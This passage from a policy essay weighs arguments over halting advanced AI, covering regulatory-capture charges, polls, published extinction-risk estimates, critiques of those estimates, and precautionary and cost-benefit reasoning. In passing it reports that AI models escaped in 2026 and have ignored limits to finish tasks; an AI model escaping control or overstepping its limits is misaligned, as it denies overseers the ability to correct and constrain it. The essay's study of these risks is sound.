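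The little evidence from Congress doesn't suggest that talk of extinction has distracted lawmakers from AI's other harms. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed a slowdown. The bill was meant to protect people from spikes in energy costs caused by data centres. Sanders's first bill gave more space to lost jobs than to extinction.

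A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss. In Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, pointed out in 2023 that whenever OpenAI called for regulation, it asked for rules only on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold. Such rules would exempt everything it was already selling. Lawmakers might then care a great deal about present harms and still pass a law that doesn't cover them. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay. In a passage that thezvi quotes with approval, he writes that complying with a new safety law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.

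### Who gains from the warnings

The simplest version of the self-interest charge is that AI companies use frightening talk to sell their products. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train", as Scientific American reported. There is now some outside evidence against him. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It found that AI's abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

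The more serious version is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a remark reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By August 2026 he was calling the companies' plans for pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

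When Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Sacks attacked the details of a bill that he said Anthropic was promoting in Congress. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he objected that it would regulate any model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, when the leading models take about 10<sup>27</sup>. A start-up that adapted somebody else's open model of that size would presumably have to follow the same rules as Anthropic with far less money.

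That would be a real burden, but the threshold is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. Sanders chose the same number, and he has no AI company to protect. Safety is also a reason to set it below today's frontier, because at the rate of algorithmic progress MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could match today's leading models in a little over four years. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in small AI companies have their own reasons to want a high threshold.

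The proposed rules differ in how much they would favour large companies. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, so they burden the small one more. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would instead delay the leader and give its rivals time to catch up, unless they were close enough to the frontier to have to wait too. Even Sanders's bill might benefit a company that was ahead when the pause began, because companies could keep selling the models they had already released while nobody could launch a better one.

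Sacks proposes that worried companies slow down by themselves and that product liability, rather than an approval regime, discipline the industry (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would work for many harms, but it deters companies through the threat of later lawsuits, and nobody would be alive to bring one after extinction.

### Can anyone check?

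Anthropic slowed down on its own, and critics then complained that they had to take its word for it. A software developer writing on Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security work is finished. During its 14-day wait, it decides which work counts as capabilities research and which as safety work, and no outsider has to check those decisions.

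The developer believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic described the delay to investors as a commercial risk, and five weeks later Amodei described it to the public as leadership on safety. The developer notes that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits to having no proof that anyone timed them. Anthropic launches products so often that almost any warning would come close to a launch.

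The wording of the bills matters more than the dates. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff. It would have let a court stop a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only to prevent an imminent disaster, defined as more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws. Two days after the report, an Anthropic employee said the company would change the provision on state laws, and Amodei wrote in a November essay that states should be free to go further. Critics can fairly ask which version the company would have accepted if the first had not leaked.

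Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes his warnings but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei compared his resident evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors work because the government requires them and can fine the bank. Karpf argues that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic but earns a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

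This is a strong argument for giving evaluators legal powers and public funding, and people who fear extinction make it too. Thezvi praises the commitment to let evaluators in, but reports that companies have not given them the full access employees have and worries that a company could easily game its risk reports. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, which suggests that if the warnings are meant to capture regulators, they are not succeeding.

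### People with nothing to sell

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to the whole charge by looking at who is worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Of the three scientists often called the godfathers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are alarmed and have no major AI company to promote, while Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried.

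Companies therefore didn't invent the fear, but academics may still not be entirely independent. The DAIR statement described those in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". A sincere executive may also propose the wrong rules. Amodei could have been sincerely afraid since 2013 and still prefer a law that is acceptable to his own company.

Campaigners also point to the breadth of their alliance. On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Sanders spoke just before Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The planned speakers included Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, and Walter Kim, head of the National Association of Evangelicals (Rozen, 2026, *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions*). Other speakers included Republican and Democratic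 members of Congress, a teachers' union president and a Catholic archbishop, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*.

None of these people sells AI models, but they don't necessarily make the same prediction about AI. The event's organisers asked for human control of AI and for companies to answer for its harms, which a person can support without any view on extinction. Unions are mainly concerned about work, and they disagree even about that. When Mueller asked Shuler in June whether she would support a moratorium on data centres, which union members build, she said no (*AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*). *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes ordinary members objecting to leaders who have embraced the technology. Bannon told the assembly that the companies were using the crisis to create "a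 moat, a cartel", so one of the alliance's best-known members believes both that the danger is real and that companies are exploiting it to capture regulation.

### Emergency politics

Securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed in the 1990s, holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that this justifies breaking the normal rules.

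On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" that threatened "the very future existence of the human race", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He said Congress might do nothing and AI might turn out well, but he would rather be "safe than sorry" (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). He also talked about jobs, privacy, children and democracy, and said recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". Outages have many causes, which are harder to sort out in an emergency. The sense of emergency also affects reporting. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models", when the company had only postponed training its next one.

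Sanders's demands were much more ordinary than his language. He compared AI companies to a maker of unsafe toys and a restaurant that poisons its customers, and inspectors deal with both under normal law. He wants Congress to debate and pass his bill, which he plans to reintroduce in January. In the theory's terms, he presented a threat to survival but didn't ask anyone to break the rules.

The same fear may lead other people to more drastic measures. Bannon told the assembly in September that the remedy had to be executive action, "not legislation", and he wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A president who declares a national emergency can use special powers from more than a hundred statutes. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", so he is unlikely to declare an emergency over it, but a later president might accept Sanders's description and choose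 executive action over legislation.

Talk of extinction could also encourage secrecy. Sanders says that superintelligence is a threat like nuclear weapons and that governments must treat it as one. The American government used the threat of nuclear weapons to justify controlling information. A 1946 law restricted knowledge about making them no matter who had worked it out, and in 1979 a judge kept the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Similar rules for AI would be particularly damaging, because outsiders need to see a company's evidence to judge whether its system is safe. MIRI's draft treaty already restricts research, and enforcing it for decades could require intrusive surveillance.

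But opponents of a halt also use the language of survival. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China, which would be "a threat to every single American". Under that argument, too, the public would give up ordinary scrutiny, in this case of the companies, for the sake of safety.

### When fear has helped

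Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, defend fear as a political force. They argue that fear of nuclear catastrophe won public support for arms control, and that pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They also cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve. On this view, imagining the worst helps people see what they need to protect. But Kritski and Almeida are writing about people's use of military AI, and they dismiss the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity as a fantasy, so they don't defend the fear behind the campaign for a halt.

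The history is more mixed than they suggest. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests. But a few years earlier, American politicians had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The gap didn't exist, but fear of it helped justify a large increase in American missiles. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it lost little by signing the 1972 convention. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

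The superpowers' shared fear of war helped them reach agreements, but their fear of each other also contributed to their arms buildup. Sanders wants Americans to fear the technology, while Johnson wants them to fear China. Warnings about extinction are therefore more likely to lead to a treaty if Chinese leaders believe them too. If only Americans do, the warnings could easily become another reason to try to build the technology before China does.

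### What the public wants

Most polls find that Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the answers depend heavily on the choices offered. An AP-NORC survey, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), asked respondents to choose among three descriptions of the pace but proposed no remedy. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about particular risks in a poll covered by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The oldest of these polls is a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

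| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support for a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | Whether various outcomes of AI's growth are a "high risk" | Hacking 73%, job losses 65%, human extinction 33% |
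| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 | Whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | 63% agree |

The Data for Progress poll is the best evidence that voters would accept a ban, and 63 per cent of Republicans supported the proposal. But the question combined a pause with a ban, so the poll doesn't show how many would support either on its own. Voters can also say yes without considering the downsides of a pause or whether China would stop.

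Those considerations came up in a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents preferred to slow AI down and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down as well, so the public faces the same difficulty as Amodei and Lifland.

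Much of the support for a ban must come from people who aren't especially afraid of extinction. If the Data for Progress and Ipsos polls describe roughly the same public, at least 35% of Americans support the bill without seeing a high risk that AI will end humanity. Some of them may think even a small risk is too much, and others may distrust the companies or fear for their jobs.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not led to sustained public campaigning. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect the story to their own lives. They become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. The study predates the escapes and resignations of 2026, which may have made extinction easier to imagine, but the strongest local action is still against data centres. Sanders told the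 Senate that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit their construction. Those voters were presumably thinking more about electricity and water than about superintelligence. Campaigners who fear extinction may therefore find it easiest to win a moratorium on data centres, which would do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

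## Can governments act on a risk nobody can measure?

Voters can support a ban on superintelligence without agreeing on how likely superintelligence is to kill them. But a government that imposes a ban has to justify it to the people it stops, and the main reason campaigners give is usually the size of the risk. Published estimates of that risk range from near zero to near certainty.

### The published estimates

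The most commonly quoted figure, 5 per cent, is the median answer from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely AI was, with no deadline, to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

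The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them took the perspective of people who already fear extinction. If others declined for the same reason, the whole field's median estimate is probably lower.

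From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on existential risks. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, tried to persuade each other. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer estimates from an expert panel, though these concern AI killing more than a tenth of humanity.

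Individual researchers have also given figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest, from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists several more. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Evan Hubinger's figure was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he rated the risk from current models as low.

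| Who | When | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%; middle half from about 0% to 1% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| AI researchers in the survey | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%; mean 16.2% |
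| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | "Doom" | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Extinction, no deadline | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown | 70% |
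| Roman Yampolskiy | Quoted in 2026 | "Doom" | 99.99% |

The estimates differ in outcome, deadline and conditions, which can make the gaps between them look smaller or larger than they are. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that people survive. Hubinger's figure is about 26 times the superforecasters', but theirs covers 78 years. If they thought the danger was the same in every decade, their figure amounts to about 0.05 per cent per decade, or one two-hundredth of his. They also made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

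The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a close variant of the 2023 question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent.

A lawmaker who asks a chatbot will probably get a figure near 10 per cent. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls. Their agreement therefore adds almost no evidence, though someone who consulted several models might mistake it for a consensus.

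### Why the numbers may mean little

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think governments should disregard estimates of its existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar cases, deducing it from a theory, or pointing to a record of good forecasts.

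Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Nothing in the past closely resembles an AI takeover, so a forecaster has to choose a loose comparison, and that choice more or less decides the estimate. A forecaster who counts past predictions of doom will put the risk near zero, while one who counts species that met a cleverer competitor will put it much higher. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) do roughly the former when they mention the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug. The record of past predictions is also bound to look reassuring, because nobody would have survived to add a correct prediction of extinction.

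Astronomers have watched thousands of small asteroids hit the Earth, and physics lets them extrapolate to the rare large ones. Nobody has a theory that allows similar extrapolation for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

That leaves the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions is no guide to this one. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so puts a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred. Each forecasts a separate set of events, from near-impossible to near-certain. Because the two differ only on the rarest events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first would need to make around a hundred million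 forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of scoring better, or a trillion under another common scoring rule. So someone who habitually exaggerated rare dangers could still have an excellent record.

The numbers are that large because the two forecasters forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, and about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. Exaggeration on the scale that worries Narayanan and Kapoor would be detectable with even fewer forecasts. If someone correctly gave each of 300 unrelated dangers a 1 per cent probability, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of them happened. The main obstacle is that nobody can list 300 dangers that resemble an AI takeover, so this objection is again about the missing reference class.

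Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can signal commitment. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who puts 0 per cent on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the people who want restrictions have to justify their figures.

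There is some evidence of error in that direction, at least in forecasts of AI's abilities. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite forecasts made in August 2021 of AI performance on four benchmarks. By June 2022 the best systems had scored outside the forecasters' 90 per cent range on two of them. But Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

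Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. Some people who give such estimates agree. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates the probability is "just making a wild guess". In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Probably nobody can justify a more precise estimate than that.

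### Deciding without a measurement

Governments often act on judgement. In 2011 American analysts gave Barack Obama estimates ranging from about 40 to 95 per cent for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. No formula could show which analyst was right. Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered a raid. But the analysts had experience hunting fugitives, and a mistaken raid would not have restricted a whole industry, as a mistaken pause on AI could.

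In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons because of a four-year-old theory, disputed by manufacturers, that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. Scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985. The theory came from well-understood chemistry, and manufacturers had other propellants, so the ban is a good precedent for acting early when the alternative is cheap.

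A government that declines to estimate the risk but lets companies build superintelligence without conditions acts as if it had judged the risk acceptable. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes philosopher Carissa Véliz, who infers from the spread of predictions that "we are clueless". That uncertainty is no more a reason to assume the risk is low than to assume it is high.

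Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. Audits and monitoring more or less meet both requirements, but a halt fails the first and letting companies carry on as they are fails the second.

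People can check some forecasts before it is too late. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project that covers losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives and involves Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered superforecasting. Its AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

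Small disasters might show whose forecasts to trust. That would partly answer an objection from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. But someone could predict power cuts and cyberattacks perfectly and still be wrong about extinction if a takeover works differently from an accident.

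### Expected value and Pascal's mugger

An expected-value calculation can use a rough number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) estimates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He agreed to advise a new institute on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

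The standard objection to this reasoning is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him tomorrow with an enormous number of extra days of happy life. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a number of days so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Anyone who always maximises expected value would therefore hand it over.

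Some arguments about extinction have this form. If extinction would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a programme with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it would save ten million lives on average, so it would be better than one certain to save nine million people now alive. But nobody could tell whether the chance was one in a billion or one in a trillion, and the difference would change the result a thousandfold.

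A 5 per cent risk to people now alive is different from the mugger's offer. The mugger can promise as many days as he likes, but campaigners can't raise the number of living people above about eight billion, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than one in twenty. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would mean about 30 million expected deaths. The mugging objection therefore doesn't apply to estimates of several per cent, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still does, because they object to how people arrived at the numbers and not to their size.

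But a government can't judge a policy without knowing how much it would lower the risk, which the surveys don't measure. Gowers' 0.1 per cent is only a supposition. Anybody can suppose a smaller cut, and with eight billion lives at stake, even a cut of 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 lives in expectation. A campaigner for almost any project could use a milder form of the mugger's method by claiming a reduction too small for anyone to check.

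The closest thing to an estimate of a policy's effect is the eight-percentage-point gap between the panel's figures for slow and rapid progress. Since the event would kill at least a tenth of humanity, that gap amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. But AI might progress slowly because it turned out to be hard to build, and such a world might be safe for reasons a law could not reproduce. The panel also did not ask about extinction.

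It also matters whether a government uses the mean or the median estimate of the risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argues that the mean is misleading when the probability of each step towards catastrophe is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If a takeover needs two things to happen, and each is equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance, the average risk is 25 per cent. But in three of the four possible combinations the risk is below 1 per cent, and in the fourth it is 98 per cent. Bates' best estimate of AI risk was 1.6 per cent.

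Someone who must decide at once and cares only about expected value should still use the 25 per cent figure. The example works better as an argument for research, because learning which combination is true would settle the decision. A pause could allow time for that research, but a permanent ban would make sense only in the fourth case.

### Better safe than sorry

Governments can apply the precautionary principle without estimating probabilities. In its modest form, which they adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments therefore don't need proof of extinction before acting, but this form doesn't specify which measures they should take. The stronger form is a definite rule that nobody may do anything risky until they have shown it to be safe.

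In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. He argues that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Applied to AI, the strong form would forbid building superintelligence, which might kill everyone. It would also forbid halting development, which might leave patients without cures, let a careless rival take the lead, or need a police state to enforce it.

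Sunstein himself accepts narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one in 2006, using conditions that John Rawls had set out for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks people should choose this way when:

1. They have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option already secures.
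3. The other options could end in something unacceptable.
4. The threat is realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument helps to establish the first condition, so it can support precaution as easily as it undermines the usual estimates. The fourth condition is at least arguable after the escapes of 2026. The second is the weakest, because a healthy person in a rich country may care little about what superintelligence could add, but someone dying of cancer cares a great deal. The third is also hard to meet, because it requires that the cautious option have no unacceptable outcome of its own, and a ban lasting decades might end in tyranny. A pause of a year or two meets the conditions better than a permanent ban.

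The principle is little help with autonomous weapons, since either having them or lacking them could lead to a lost war. It clearly supports banning machines from launching nuclear weapons, because the worst outcome of allowing it is an accidental nuclear war, while the worst outcome of a ban is that a state whose leaders had died might fail to retaliate.

### What present citizens would pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify government action. They reject the usual longtermist argument as a guide for governments because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and a democratic government that demanded them would lose the support of most voters.

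Their calculation uses a figure that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Agencies find out how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, for instance by looking at the extra wages in dangerous jobs, and work out the value of saving one life on average. Shulman and Thornley use the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million. They consider a ten-year package of vaccines, disease detection, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. If Americans faced the same danger as everybody else, each would be about 0.055 points less likely to die, and the benefit would be

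0.00055 × 330 million people × $7 million ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion

The last term discounts the benefit at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if future generations didn't count.

Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a judgement. They defend it as a low bar, because the package would only have to prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds that fit the present evidence, and they think 0.5 points is more realistic. The 0.1 figure is in a sense another made-up number, but their conclusion would hold even if it were a third too high.

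Their argument supports much less than campaigners want. They recommend spending up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance, and they want governments to commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command. They do not propose a halt, and they warn that very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures.

Governments can use the method to work out how far a halt would have to cut the risk to justify its cost. By Shulman and Thornley's formula, a cut of one percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion. If a halt cost Americans 1 per cent of their national income for ten years, or about $3 trillion, it would have to cut the risk by almost half a point. If it cost 10 per cent, it would have to cut the risk by more than 4.6 points. Nobody has measured the cost or the cut, and the two are probably linked, because an AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would probably also be powerful enough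 to make people much richer.

The formula is also less reliable for large risks. A benefit of $6.5 trillion is about $20,000 for every American, including children, and many families could not pay that even to save their lives. Agencies intended the method for changes in risk of around one in 10,000.

This approach works best for cheap precautions. A rule that cut the chance of the same catastrophe by one in a million would be worth about $650 million to Americans alone. Keeping machines from launching nuclear weapons costs almost nothing, so it would be justified even if it reduced the risk very little.

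### Reasons that other citizens can accept

A majority might accept all these calculations and still owe an explanation to the people it overrules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Philosophers call this idea public justification, and Rawls gave its best-known account. A law that bans pork because God forbids eating it fails the test, since citizens who don't share that belief have no reason to accept the law. A speed limit passes, because even people who like to drive fast have a reason to want fewer crashes.

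Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about AI seldom disagree over whether extinction would be bad, so the wish to avoid it easily passes Rawls's test. But Rawls thought governments should also rely on common sense and uncontroversial science when they settle the facts. Predictions of an AI takeover are very controversial, so on a strict reading they cannot justify a government halting AI development. The same reading would have ruled out the 1978 ban on aerosols, which suggests it is too strict.

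The test can also work against the companies, because people whom a project might kill can ask for a justification too, and a low estimate of the risk is as easy to reject as a high one. Véliz points out that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones who decide. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state coerces companies when it forbids their work but coerces nobody by leaving them alone. Yet states forbid drunk driving before anyone gets hurt, to protect other road users, though anybody can look up how often drunk drivers crash, which isn't possible for existential risk from AI.

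The more a rule restricts people, the more evidence should be needed to justify it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still accept that a company should let outsiders test a system after its models have broken into another company, but could reasonably reject an order to stop work for decades. A halt is easier to justify if it expires soon unless lawmakers vote to renew it, because opponents get regular chances to end it.

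### The three prohibitions compared

The table rates each prohibition on the criteria that matter under the four standards. Evidence and cost affect both kinds of calculation, reversibility (how easily governments could undo a rule that proved mistaken) matters most for precaution, and other grounds help with public justification. The ratings are judgements, and readers who disagree with the reasons can change them.

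| Prohibition | Evidence | Cost | Reversibility | Grounds other than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on advanced AI | Moderate for the danger, weak for the remedy | High, but unknown | Good at first, then worse | Some, mostly for milder rules |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Strong on legal problems, weak on escalation | Moderate and uneven | Good | Strong |
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Strong | Very low | Very good | Strong |

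The evidence of danger behind a moratorium is moderate. AI models have already ignored limits to finish a task, and some of their developers say they can't yet control a superintelligence. The evidence that a moratorium would work is weak, because forecasts of a pause depend on guesses about how fast safety research would progress and whether rivals would stop. The world would also give up whatever advanced AI could have done in the meantime, a large loss that nobody can specify.

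Governments could easily lift a moratorium after six months, but after ten years cheaper chips would make restarting development more dangerous, and officials whose jobs depended on the ban might resist lifting it. The deaths that AI could have prevented in that time would also be irreversible. Job losses, cyberattacks and electricity bills are other reasons to regulate AI, but they support licences, liability and limits on data centres, and hardly anyone would halt the technology everywhere because of them.

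Campaigners against autonomous weapons have strong evidence that a commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't apply the law of war. They have much less evidence that these weapons would make a great war more likely, since the weapons could also give leaders more time before anyone dies. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel ranked autonomous or AI-assisted military systems among the more likely sources of a major AI accident, behind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, but that ranking covers much smaller harms than a great war.

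A ban on autonomous weapons would be a moderate disadvantage for most states and a severe one for an army whose enemy jams its radio links. It would also hurt states that complied more than states that cheated. The ban would be easy to reverse. Several European states bordering Russia left the landmine treaty after the invasion of Ukraine, and a factory that makes remotely piloted drones could soon make autonomous ones. This makes a ban less risky to adopt, but also less likely to last through a war. The other grounds for a ban are strong because worries about civilians, accountability and dignity don't depend on the risk of extinction.

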